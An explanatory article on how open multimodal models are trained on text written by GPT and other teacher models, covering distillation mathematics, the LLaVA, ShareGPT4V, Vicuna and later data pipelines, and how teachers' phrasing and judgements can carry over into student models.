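# Training open multimodal models on GPT-generated data, and what it does to their values and judgements

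## What it means to train one model on another's outputs

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input, so a user can show it a photograph and ask about it. Some of these models are closed, such as OpenAI's GPT models, which run on the company's servers and whose outputs are all that outsiders can see. Others have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and train them further. Since 2023, developers of open models have often used a GPT model to write part of their training data. Data that a model writes or labels in place of a person is called synthetic data. The model that produces the data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Distillation means training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

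Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) give a clear example in *ShareGPT4V*. They sent about 100,000 images to GPT-4 Vision, then OpenAI's most advanced model with image input, and asked for a detailed description of each. One sample photograph shows a boy at bat in a baseball game. A human annotator had captioned it in eleven words, while GPT-4 Vision wrote four paragraphs. These describe the uniform, the helmet, the chalk lines and the fence, then a stance that "exudes determination and focus" and spectators whose presence "adds a sense of anticipation and excitement to the scene", although the standard instructions had asked for confident content only, with as little aesthetic description as possible.

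Chen and colleagues then trained an open captioning model on the 100,000 descriptions, keeping the baseball photograph out of the training set. The model's caption for that photograph still ends the sentence about the spectators with the same ten words, from "adds" to "scene", though nothing in the picture requires them. The model had learned what GPT-4 Vision tends to write about crowds as well as how to recognize one.

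### The parts of a multimodal model

Most open multimodal models have three parts. Chen and colleagues used the design of LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced.

The first part is a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors. In Chen and colleagues' model this is CLIP, an OpenAI network with open weights. It cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 vectors. A language model cannot use these directly, because it expects vectors of the kind it assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words). A connector, or projector, converts the one into the other. In the original LLaVA the connector is a single matrix *W*:

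$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ the converted ones. Later models mostly use a small two-layer network. The third part is the language model itself, here an open chat model by the name of Vicuna. It reads the converted image vectors together with the user's question and predicts the answer one token at a time.

Developers rarely train all this from scratch. They start with an encoder already trained on image–text pairs and a language model already trained on text. Liu and colleagues trained their model in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only the connector, using 595,000 images with short captions. They then updated the connector and the language model together, using 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning answers from GPT models. This second stage is fine-tuning, which means further training an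 existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, still describe training the connector first, followed by joint training, as the standard pipeline. Larger projects add steps. The report on NVIDIA's open model, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), lists seven stages of supervised fine-tuning, starting with a warm-up of the connector alone, and then reinforcement learning, which updates the model based on scores for its own answers.

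The training stage that uses the teacher's text probably matters a good deal. Gröger and colleagues found that 10 to 20% of the usual 558,000 captions gave most of the benefit of the connector stage. They also computed a connector from summary statistics of the encoder and the language model, with no paired captions. It beat the trained connector in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model and reached 98% of its score on average in the other four, with the remaining gaps mostly in reading text within images. If captions do so little in that stage, the model has little opportunity to pick up the teacher's habits there and is more likely to do so in the joint stage, when the language model's own weights are updated. This is an inference, since Gröger and colleagues measured skill and not values. It also doesn't hold for some models. Chen and colleagues updated the language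 model and half of the encoder's layers during the caption stage too, so the synthetic captions helped train every part of the model.

Models other than GPT can also generate training data. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) used Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weights model, to rewrite the captions of its training images.

### Two forms of distillation

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wrote the conversion with an extra number *T*, the temperature:

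$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*. *T* is normally 1, and a higher *T* flattens the distribution, which raises the probabilities of unlikely options. They argued that this helps because a model's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the probability of its being a carrot. A student trained on both probabilities learns something about which classes the teacher treats as similar.

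The first form of distillation therefore matches the whole distribution. With *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, the usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher thinks likely. In practice developers often mix it with the ordinary loss on known correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combined form:

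$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

where α sets the balance and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct token. The factor $T^2$ is there because a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the first term by about that much.

An experiment in the 2015 paper shows how much information a full distribution can carry. Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits into a student network, but removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, a bias that made the student too unlikely to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The student had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

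The second form needs only text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on machine translation and wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences. In the notation above, with *x* for the input and *y* for a complete output, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{seq}} = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible sentence. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single sentence, the best one that a search through the teacher's outputs could find, and trained the student on that. In a footnote they mention the alternative of sampling a sentence from the teacher, and this is closer to what happens when a developer asks a GPT model for a caption. Either way the loss reduces to ordinary training on a text $\hat{y}$ that the teacher wrote:

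$$L \approx -\sum_{j} \log q(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

For a multimodal student, *x* is the image plus the question, and the loss is a sum over the answer's tokens only. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA this way.

The two forms are closely related because the sequence loss equals the KL divergence between teacher and student plus a term that depends only on the teacher. On average and at *T* = 1, training on sampled text therefore moves the student in the same direction as matching the full distribution, but with much more noise. Kim and Rush found that in German-to-English translation, the single best sentence from their search held about 1.3% of the teacher's probability. The equivalence also assumes that developers keep everything the teacher writes. If they remove answers they dislike, the student learns from the filtered distribution instead.

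### Why closed models leave only the text

Matching full distributions requires the teacher's probabilities at every position. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, point out that a proprietary model such as GPT-5 returns only text. They add that teacher and student may split text into tokens differently, in which case even published probabilities would not line up. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) makes the same point about methods that need the teacher's next-token distribution over a shared vocabulary.

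Developers who want a GPT model as a teacher mostly fine-tune the student on its answers. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for closed teachers. Newer methods add feedback on the student's own attempts but still rely on the teacher's text responses alone, as when GPT-5.2 taught a small Qwen model in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Developers also face a legal obstacle. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that the terms of most commercial model services forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

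Fine-tuning a model on another model's text can lead it to copy the other's phrasing. Ye and colleagues trained a Qwen model on answers from GPT-5-Chat and counted how many short word sequences it shared with its teacher. Plain fine-tuning produced more overlap than their own method but lower quality scores. The scores came from GPT-4o, so they deserve some caution, but the overlap is a simple count.

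### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the picture shows a woman in a white coat, the caption so far reads "The woman is a", and only three next tokens are possible. The teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 0.6, "doctor" 0.3 and "scientist" 0.1. The student starts with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, in the same order.

Hinton and colleagues derived the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to each logit. At *T* = 1, it is the student's probability minus the teacher's, $q_i - p_i$. This is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for "nurse" and +0.2 for each of the other two. Training moves the logits against the gradient, so a step size of 1, far larger than a real one, would raise the logit for "nurse" by 0.4 and lower each of the others by 0.2.

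When the student trains on text alone, it gets one caption, which says "nurse", instead of the teacher's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss treats the caption as a target of 1, 0 and 0, so the gradient becomes −0.8, +0.5 and +0.3, a larger push in the same direction.

| Next token | Teacher | Student before | After a step on the full distribution | After a step on one sampled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
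| nurse | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| doctor | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| scientist | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

In other captions of similar pictures, the teacher will write "doctor" or "scientist", and those words push the student in the opposite direction. The average of the three possible pushes, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is −0.4, +0.2 and +0.2, which is exactly the gradient from the full distribution.

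Neither calculation includes the reason for the teacher's preference. The woman may be wearing a nurse's badge, the teacher's own training text may have paired women with nursing, the developer's prompt may have hinted at it, or the sampling may have come out that way by chance. The update is the same in every case. This is also why distillation is useful, since the student can learn correct knowledge in the same way without anyone having to spell it out. In a real model, the logits also depend on weights that are used for many other inputs, so training on this caption can change what the student writes about pictures that the teacher never described.

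### Values and judgements as things to measure

As a working definition, a model's values and judgements are tendencies in its output that a test can measure: which option it chooses in a dilemma, whether it labels a described act as wrong, which requests it refuses, whether its answers change when only the gender or ethnicity of the person in a picture changes, and how it rates other models' answers. Each of these tendencies is a disposition. Measuring them does not require an answer to the hard question of whether a model holds values in the sense that a person does.

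The mechanism above makes the transfer of dispositions possible but not certain. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that distillation constrains only the outputs that someone observed and trained on. A student can match its teacher's benchmark score and still differ in which requests it refuses or how it treats subgroups. He proposes measuring each such trait separately, as the average difference between teacher and student on inputs chosen to bring it out. This is the right kind of measurement for dispositions too, but a small difference does not show that the student got the trait from the teacher, because both may have learned it from similar web text. To show inheritance, a study also needs a comparison student with the same starting weights and prompts but a different teacher, or none.

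### Writer of training data, writer of test items, judge

A GPT model can affect a student model's reported results in three ways. It can write training data, which changes the student's weights. It can write test items, which determines in advance what counts as a good answer. It can also score the answers as a judge model. The first role includes more than captioning. *The Synergy between Data and Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats creating, transforming, filtering and evaluating data as separate jobs for a model. A GPT model that only chooses which examples to keep also shapes what the student learns.

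Studies often use GPT models both to produce training data and to test the resulting model. Chen and colleagues trained their model on descriptions from GPT-4 Vision. Their eleven benchmarks include SEED-Bench, whose questions were produced with GPT-4's help, and MM-Vet, which uses GPT-4 to score the answers. Their model scored 69.7 on SEED-Bench and 37.6 on MM-Vet, compared with 66.2 and 30.5 for the LLaVA-1.5 model of the same size. The gain on MM-Vet could come from better descriptions, from GPT-4 giving higher marks to prose like its own, or from both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. On VQA-v2, where people wrote both the questions and the reference answers, the score rose from 78.5 to 80.6, so at least some of the improvement does not depend on a GPT model's judgement.

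## How GPT outputs enter multimodal training data

The developer of an open multimodal model can train it on captions or answers requested from a GPT model, use captions from another model that learned captioning from GPT, or start from a language model already fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies. Some models combine all three. In each case the text contains small judgements that nobody requested, such as which objects to mention, whether to call an adult a mother or a woman, whether to add a warning, and when to admit that a picture doesn't show enough to answer a question. Some of these judgements come from the teacher model and some from the developer's prompt, and switching to another teacher would change only those that come from the teacher.

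### LLaVA: dialogues about pictures that GPT-4 never saw

*Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) recounts that no strong teacher model with image input was publicly available when Liu and colleagues built LLaVA's training data in early 2023. They therefore had to describe pictures to a text-only model in words and numbers. They used COCO, a collection of photographs with human annotations. For each photograph, GPT-4 received five short captions and a list of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around objects. Each box had a label such as "suitcase" and four numbers that placed its corners as fractions of the picture's width and height. Liu and colleagues also considered ChatGPT, but it read the coordinates poorly.

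For conversations, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to answer as if it were looking at the image. They asked for questions about the types, number, actions and positions of objects, and only those with a definite answer. They also asked for some harder questions about background knowledge or events, with enough detail to make the answers "more convincing and well-organized". Each request included a few example answers that they had designed by hand. Apart from COCO's annotations, these examples were the only human contribution to the data.

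The result was 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers to reasoning questions. The reasoning questions, almost half the set, are more about what a picture implies than what it contains, so they leave the most room for the teacher model's judgement.

The following example is invented, but it keeps to the published format.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Input: captions | "A woman and a little boy at a kitchen counter." "A mother teaches her son to bake." "Two people making dough." "A boy with flour on his hands next to a lady." "Someone mixing something in a bowl." |
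| Input: boxes | person [0.18, 0.10, 0.47, 0.98]; person [0.50, 0.35, 0.69, 0.97]; bowl [0.44, 0.60, 0.58, 0.74]; knife [0.72, 0.70, 0.83, 0.73] |
| Output: conversation (one question) | How many people are in the kitchen? There are two people, a mother and her young son. |
| Output: description | A mother and her young son are baking at a kitchen counter. A bowl stands between them, and a knife lies on the counter to the right of the boy. |
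| Output: reasoning | What should the mother keep in mind? She should keep the knife out of her son's reach. Baking together can also teach him patience and strengthen their bond. |

Only one of the five captions calls the woman a mother. GPT-4 cannot check the picture, so it has to choose a word, and the student model then learns to identify a mother in similar pictures. None of the captions mentions the knife, but someone drew a box around it, so it appears in the description and then in a warning. Chen and colleagues noticed that descriptions in the real LLaVA data often include objects in obscure corners of the picture because those objects happened to have boxes.

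Liu and colleagues' example of people loading luggage into a car shows the errors that can arise when GPT describes an image it cannot see. The list of bounding boxes includes a backpack and a suitcase that overlap by about 95%, so they are probably one bag labelled twice. The description counts both, reporting two backpacks and two suitcases. The reasoning answer also includes advice to consider the passengers' comfort and keep the driver's view clear, which no caption mentions.

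The prompt contributed to this cautious, advisory tone, so it can't all be attributed to GPT-4. One of the example answers in the prompt, about a fire hydrant in deep snow, discusses blocked access in emergencies, slippery roads, trouble getting to school and damage to roofs. A model given this answer as a pattern will look for hazards in a car park too. To separate GPT-4's own tendency from the developers' influence, researchers would need to run the same captions and boxes with different example answers, or with a different teacher.

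The prompt also excluded questions without a confident answer, which gave GPT-4 fewer chances to decline and removed most uncertainty before training began. One sample answer does show how to be unsure, by stating that the photo doesn't settle what kind of skiing a person is doing and then picking the likelier kind, but the written rule discourages such answers.

Gaps of this sort can affect how a model answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, the follow-up that introduced LLaVA-1.5, that the first LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, which they attributed to a lack of such questions in its training data. After they added the human-written questions and answers of VQA-v2, the score on MME, a test made of yes/no questions, rose from 809.6 to 1197.0. The original tendency probably came from what the training set left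 out, though it could look like a judgement about the pictures.

All 158,000 examples went into LLaVA's second training stage. GPT-4 also helped word the caption requests for the first stage, but those requests don't count towards the loss.

Once GPT-4 could take images as input, other developers tried to correct the data. *To See is to Believe* (2023) shows several wrong question–answer pairs from LLaVA's set and replaces the set with answers from GPT-4V (GPT-4 Vision), which received each image with its bounding boxes. Adding the LLaVA data back improved benchmark scores further, so developers who care about those scores have a reason to keep the old dialogues, including the wrong ones.

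### ShareGPT4V and GPT data at one remove

GPT-4 Vision wrote the captions for ShareGPT4V from the images themselves. About 50,000 of the 100,000 images came from COCO, 30,000 from collections of web images and 20,000 from SAM, a dataset for teaching models to outline objects. About 2,000 more showed text, artworks, landmarks or celebrities.

Chen and colleagues combined a general prompt with a specific one for each image source. They wanted captions that contain knowledge, so that a caption would identify Einstein instead of just describing an old man. For celebrity pictures they put the person's name in the prompt, and for landmarks the name of the place, so GPT-4 Vision did not have to recognise anyone's face. The developers therefore decided which people were named, while GPT-4 Vision's output determined how everyone else was described.

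The baseball picture from the previous section shows one such choice. The human caption calls the batter "a young boy". GPT-4 Vision wrote "a young baseball player" and then "their hands", avoiding gender. Share-Captioner, which Chen and colleagues trained on GPT-4 Vision's captions, copied "young baseball player" but then wrote "his eyes" and "his body". One picture can't show how often such partial copying happens.

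GPT-4 Vision also mentions much more than people do. Its captions average 942 characters, compared with 52 for the human captions in COCO. People who type captions tend to name only a few prominent things, so Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, had annotators describe pictures aloud instead. Some of GPT's extra length is stock phrasing; *Efficient Multimodal Dataset Distillation via Generative Models* (2025) notes that GPT captions are long and often contain chat phrases such as "the image contains".

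Chen and colleagues tested the quality of the 100,000 captions by training on them. They used them to replace the detailed captions in the fine-tuning data of several open models, and the models' scores went up. Replacing only 3.5% of LLaVA-1.5's data raised the 13-billion-parameter version's scores by 22.0 points on MME and 1.3 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test. This is good evidence that the captions are useful, but the experiment doesn't test how they describe people, because a caption can help a model answer benchmark questions and still contain a guess about someone's mood or occupation.

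The team used its own captioner, Share-Captioner, to go beyond 100,000 captions at an acceptable cost. It generated 1.2 million more: 118,000 for COCO images, 570,000 for SAM images and 558,000 for the images that LLaVA-1.5 uses in its first stage. This took about 44 days of computing on a single A100 chip, or the equivalent on several.

These 1.2 million captions come from GPT only indirectly, since Share-Captioner wrote them after learning from GPT-4 Vision what a good caption looks like. A search of the dataset for GPT's own output would miss them and find only about 8% of the total, but the two sets of captions are hard to tell apart. Nouns make up 27.3% of the words in GPT-4 Vision's captions and 27.4% in Share-Captioner's, while adjectives make up 9.5% and 8.8%. When ten volunteers compared captions for 100 images, they preferred GPT-4 Vision's in 38.2% of cases and Share-Captioner's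 in 35.3%, and found the rest comparable.

The second step also changes something that is easy to overlook. GPT-4 Vision's captions depended on the image and on the prompt, and the prompts differed. Despite their standard instructions, Chen and colleagues asked for aesthetic description of some of the images. Share-Captioner works with one general instruction for everything. If *x* is the image, *s* the prompt that GPT-4 Vision received and *y* the caption, then an ideal captioner would learn the average over prompts:

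$$q(y \mid x) \approx \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, s)$$

If a fifth of the street scenes had carried the aesthetic request, the captioner would write aesthetic prose about at least a fifth of new street scenes without being asked. A style that was originally requested becomes a default. This may partly explain why Share-Captioner describes three old suitcases on a lawn as "waiting patiently for their next journey", although GPT-4 Vision had also written this way without a request.

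Captions that name celebrities have a similar problem. GPT-4 Vision copied the name from its prompt, but Share-Captioner, trained on the same caption, has to produce it from the face alone. This training rewards Share-Captioner for recognizing familiar faces and for guessing the names of unfamiliar ones. The effect is probably small because the set has only about 500 celebrity pictures, but Chen and colleagues did not measure it.

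Chen and colleagues used the 1.2 million captions in the first training stage. For fine-tuning, they replaced LLaVA's 23,000 descriptions with 23,000 of the original 100,000 captions. To isolate the effect of the first stage, they trained twice on the same 558,000 images in the same way, once with captions from BLIP, an older captioning model, and once with captions from Share-Captioner. The Share-Captioner run scored 2.1 points higher on MMBench and 2.0 points higher on SEED-Bench.

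Captions written by models trained on GPT outputs can also be used to train vision encoders. *OpenVision 2* (2025) describes how an earlier version of the project trained its vision encoders on new captions that a LLaVA-type model wrote for all of DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images. If that model was trained on the usual LLaVA data, GPT-4's patterns of what to mention in an image influenced the vision encoders too, though a description of that training step would not name any GPT model.

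The older sets are also still used. The fine-tuning mix in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) includes LLaVA's 58,000 conversations, its 77,000 reasoning answers and ShareGPT4V's 100,000 captions. *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (2026) trains on both parts of ShareGPT4V.

### Language models that had already learned from ChatGPT

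A multimodal model can carry GPT habits even if people wrote every caption in its training data, because the language model inside it has a history of its own. LLaVA's language model is Vicuna, which LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) introduced as a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. (ShareGPT4V has a similar name, but its captions do not come from this site.)

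LMSYS processed the conversations only lightly. It converted the web pages to plain formatted text, removed some inappropriate or low-quality samples, and split long conversations to fit the model's input limit. It then trained LLaMA with a loss on ChatGPT's replies alone, using the users' messages only as context. LLaMA was therefore trained to reproduce the tone and layout of the replies as well as their facts, and any refusal that got through the filter would have counted as a correct answer.

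Users chose what to ask ChatGPT and which conversations to post, so no single prompt produced Vicuna's training data. ChatGPT's developers had already shaped how it would answer. LMSYS said it had no plan to release the conversations, so outsiders can't count how many contain a refusal, a disclaimer or a moral opinion. LMSYS also said that Vicuna may fail to identify itself accurately. It lists this as a weakness of language models in general, but training on ChatGPT's replies could also explain it.

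Such habits may or may not survive the later training on images. In their note on risks, Liu and colleagues warn that LLaVA can inherit biases from the language model and from the CLIP encoder. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023) reports related measurements, but of skill rather than habits. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 79.9 on a set of 80 chat questions and 55.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After visual fine-tuning with no text-only data, it scored 79.6 and 55.0. The 33-billion-parameter model's chat score also barely changed, from 85.6 to 85.3, but its MMLU score fell from 59.0 to 56.1.

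So visual fine-tuning preserved most of Vicuna's skills, and it probably preserved Vicuna's dispositions too. But the study suggests that the long answers and reasoning questions GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA's data helped preserve the language skills, so the visual data may also have reinforced ChatGPT-like habits. If a LLaVA model adds a safety warning to a picture of a kitchen, the habit could have come from ChatGPT through Vicuna, from GPT-4 through the 158,000 examples, or from both. A clean test would apply the same visual data to a language model never trained on ChatGPT conversations.

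LLaVA-1.5 made the sources of GPT's influence harder to separate. In *Improved Baselines*, Liu and colleagues added ShareGPT conversations to the visual fine-tuning data, so the model was trained on ChatGPT's replies a second time. Adding them raised the MME score from 1469.2 to 1510.7 and the MM-Vet score from 30.7 to 31.1.

### Newer pipelines: repair, voting and open teachers

By 2026 GPT models were still writing training data, but often as one step in a longer process. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe the data behind Microsoft's 15-billion-parameter open-weights model in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*. They began with existing open datasets. A person spent five to ten minutes looking through samples from each one, then sorted the datasets by their main fault, such as good questions with wrong answers, questions that could not be answered from the image, broken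 images or formatting errors.

The team left good data mostly unchanged. Where answers were wrong or captions were poor, it used GPT-4o and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that accept images, to write new ones. For some of the data, the same models then verified the results or voted on them. The team dropped several datasets that still had too many wrong answers. It also used models to write better questions for good images, mostly without success. Most of the repaired data presumably went into the second of three training stages, which has 62.8 million samples and updates every part of the model. The first stage trains only the connector, on a small amount of clean captions, and the team saw no benefit from using more.

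The teacher in this pipeline, GPT-4o, can see the picture, so it is less likely to count the same suitcase twice. People also make a first selection. But GPT-4o now checks its own output, so a misreading it makes every time will pass the check.

Voting has a less obvious effect. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the teacher gives the first with probability *p*. If the developer draws *n* independent answers (*n* odd) and keeps the majority, the first answer enters the training data with probability

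$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If the teacher gives an answer with probability *p* = 0.6, that answer wins a majority of five votes with probability 0.68, and of twenty-five votes with probability 0.85. This helps with a geometry problem, because the more frequent answer is usually correct. If the question is whether a person in a photograph looks threatening, the same procedure turns the teacher's mild leaning into a strong one in the data. This example illustrates a risk of voting rather than a finding about the model Aneja and colleagues trained, since they used voting only where they thought it appropriate and much of their data concerns mathematics, science and computer screens.

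Other pipelines from 2026 use the GPT model at a different stage. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini before the images exist. It starts with 413,700 web captions and keeps 30,000 that are fluent and mention at least two concrete objects. GPT-5-mini rewrites each caption as a prompt for an image generator and lists the objects in it, along with plausible decoys. The images and lists are then used to build preference data, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. If a caption says only "a nurse at a desk", GPT-5-mini's rewrite can specify the nurse's age, sex and surroundings, which the generator then draws. Checking the text against the picture later would reveal no error, because the picture was made to fit the text.

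An OpenAI model also does some of the filtering there. The pipeline measures fluency with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, through its perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(w_j \mid w_{<j})\Big)$$

where the $w_j$ are the *n* tokens of the caption. Perplexity is low when GPT-2 finds each next token likely. Broken sentences score badly, as intended, but unusual names and non-standard English probably do too, so the filter may remove some ways of describing people before GPT-5-mini writes anything.

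A developer can also leave fewer choices to the teacher model. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) uses GPT-4o to describe parts of photographs for a model that operates software. The pipeline picks five regions at random from each SAM image and GPT-4o describes each one, so GPT-4o chooses how to describe a region but not which regions to describe. The samples are used for pre-training or a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, earlier in training than LLaVA's dialogues.

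More significantly, some developers no longer need a closed teacher. In *MMFineReason*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of reasoning examples using only open models that they ran themselves. Their pipeline first rewords questions that call for a direct answer so that they call for careful reasoning. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open-weights model from Alibaba, then receives an image and a question and has to write its reasoning in four phases: extract the information, set up the problem, solve it and validate the solution.

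The filters are more explicit than anything in the LLaVA or ShareGPT4V papers. They remove solutions that are shorter than 100 words or in the wrong format, and flag those that contain the same run of 50 words or tokens at least three times. They also check the final answer against the reference answer, which eliminates about 20% of the examples. This leaves 1.8 million of the 2.3 million examples. Lin and colleagues used most of them to fine-tune smaller Qwen3-VL models and reserved 40,000 for reinforcement learning. The students therefore belong to the same model family as their teacher, and could pick up GPT's habits only from older material, such as questions in the source datasets or text in Qwen's own training.

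Switching the teacher model from GPT to Qwen replaces GPT's unrequested judgements with Qwen's. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) uses a small Qwen model to caption images for training an image generator. Its prompt demands absolute accuracy and forbids the captioner to "imagine, hallucinate or hint at" anything that is not in the picture. GPT-4 Vision received a similar instruction in 2023 and followed it only in part.

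The answer check in MMFineReason is a stronger control than a prompt, but it depends on having reference answers. Most problems in that dataset have them; 79.4% of it is mathematics and 13.8% is science. There is no reference answer for whether a stranger in a photograph looks "determined" or "angry".

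## How many open multimodal models were trained on GPT outputs

Nobody appears to have published a complete count of open multimodal models trained on GPT outputs. The best starting point is a 2024 table in which Deitke and colleagues compared Molmo, their family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI, with its competitors. Developers had released both weights and data for seven of the other open models, and the researchers marked five of those as trained on data from a closed multimodal model. For nine more, developers had released the weights but not the data, so the table doesn't show whether a closed model helped to train them.

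### What the 2024 table counts

The five marked models are two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, two sizes of Cambrian-1, and xGen-MM-interleave. The two unmarked ones are the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4 also wrote much of LLaVA's data, but from captions and bounding boxes, without access to the images. Deitke and colleagues use the word "distilled" only for data generated by a closed *multimodal* model, because they were concerned with whether anyone could rebuild a model without depending on such a system. The distinction matters much less for inherited judgements, because a text-only teacher model also determines what the data mentions and how it describes people.

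The mark doesn't show which closed model generated the data. Deitke and colleagues cite ShareGPT4V as their example of such data, so GPT-4 Vision is a reasonable guess in most of the five cases.

Molmo also counts under a broader definition. One part of its training data, PixMo-Docs, consists of charts, tables, diagrams and other documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, wrote the code that draws them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote questions and answers from that code without being shown the images. These examples make up about 14% of Molmo's fine-tuning mix. Deitke and colleagues argue that using closed language models is acceptable because open ones can replace them once they are good enough, whereas using one multimodal model to build another is circular. That is a fair argument about openness, but Molmo still learned to reproduce text that GPT-4o-mini wrote. That text probably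 contains little moral judgement, since it is about things like bar charts.

| What counts as training on a closed model's outputs | Models, without Molmo | Families, without Molmo | Models, with Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a closed multimodal model that saw the image | 5 of 7 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 11 |
| Text from any closed model, with or without the image | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 11 of 11 |

The share therefore ranges from under half to all of the models with open data. The table includes a column for families because two sizes of one model usually share their training data, so they aren't independent cases.

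The nine models with closed data (PaliGemma, Phi-3.5-Vision, Pixtral, and two sizes each of Qwen2-VL, InternVL2 and Llama 3.2 Vision) add far more uncertainty. If none of them learned from a closed multimodal model, the narrow definition covers 5 of the 16 open-weights models outside the Molmo family, or 31%. If all of them did, it covers 14, or 88%. Deitke and colleagues chose models worth benchmarking rather than a random sample, so even an exact figure for these 16 would not describe open models in general.

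Another gap is that the language model inside each multimodal model may already have been trained on ChatGPT outputs. None of the seven models with open data uses a language model whose training data is public. Of the four Molmo models, only the two smaller ones, built on the institute's OLMo models, use a language model with public training data. The other two use Qwen2, whose developers released only the weights.

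### Releases from 2025 and 2026

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a successor to Molmo that also handles video, lists twelve open-weights models from outside the Molmo family. Eight have closed data, among them Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.1V, and four have open data. Unlike the 2024 table, this one doesn't mark which of the four learned from a closed model, though the text describes the captions behind one of them, LLaVA-Video, as GPT-generated. This shows only that at least one of the four learned from a closed model, a much weaker result than the 2024 count. The share of models with closed data is 8 of 12, compared with 9 of 16 in 2024, but the two tables cover different tasks and can't establish a trend.

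Reports on individual models and datasets are more informative, and several still name GPT. Aneja and colleagues state that GPT-4o and o4-mini rewrote answers and captions for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces FOVIT, a fine-tuning set that GPT-4 and GPT-4V annotated. It says that synthetic data is widely used among leading open models, and warns that a teacher model's hallucinations and biases can pass into the dataset.

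Other developers train on GPT text by reusing older datasets. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026), released in May by Glint Lab and two partner labs, trains on parts of LLaVA-Video-178K, a collection of 1.6 million captions, questions and answers. Clark and colleagues describe the captions as GPT-generated, so the new model has probably learned from GPT even if its developers never sent OpenAI any videos. The developers also reused two large datasets from the model's predecessor without changes.

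Developers can call a model open without naming the model that wrote its training data. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes its models as fully open, and anyone can download the 85 million image–text pairs, 850 times as many captions as GPT-4 Vision wrote for ShareGPT4V. But the paper says only that "a powerful captioner" wrote the captions in English and Chinese, and that duplicates and overlong text were then filtered out. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) is equally vague, saying that "a powerful LLM API" turned each of about 80 million sampled captions into several questions and answers, working from the caption alone. Its developers note that language models often produce uniform phrasing, but they found that scores kept rising as they trained on more of this data, up to 180 million samples.

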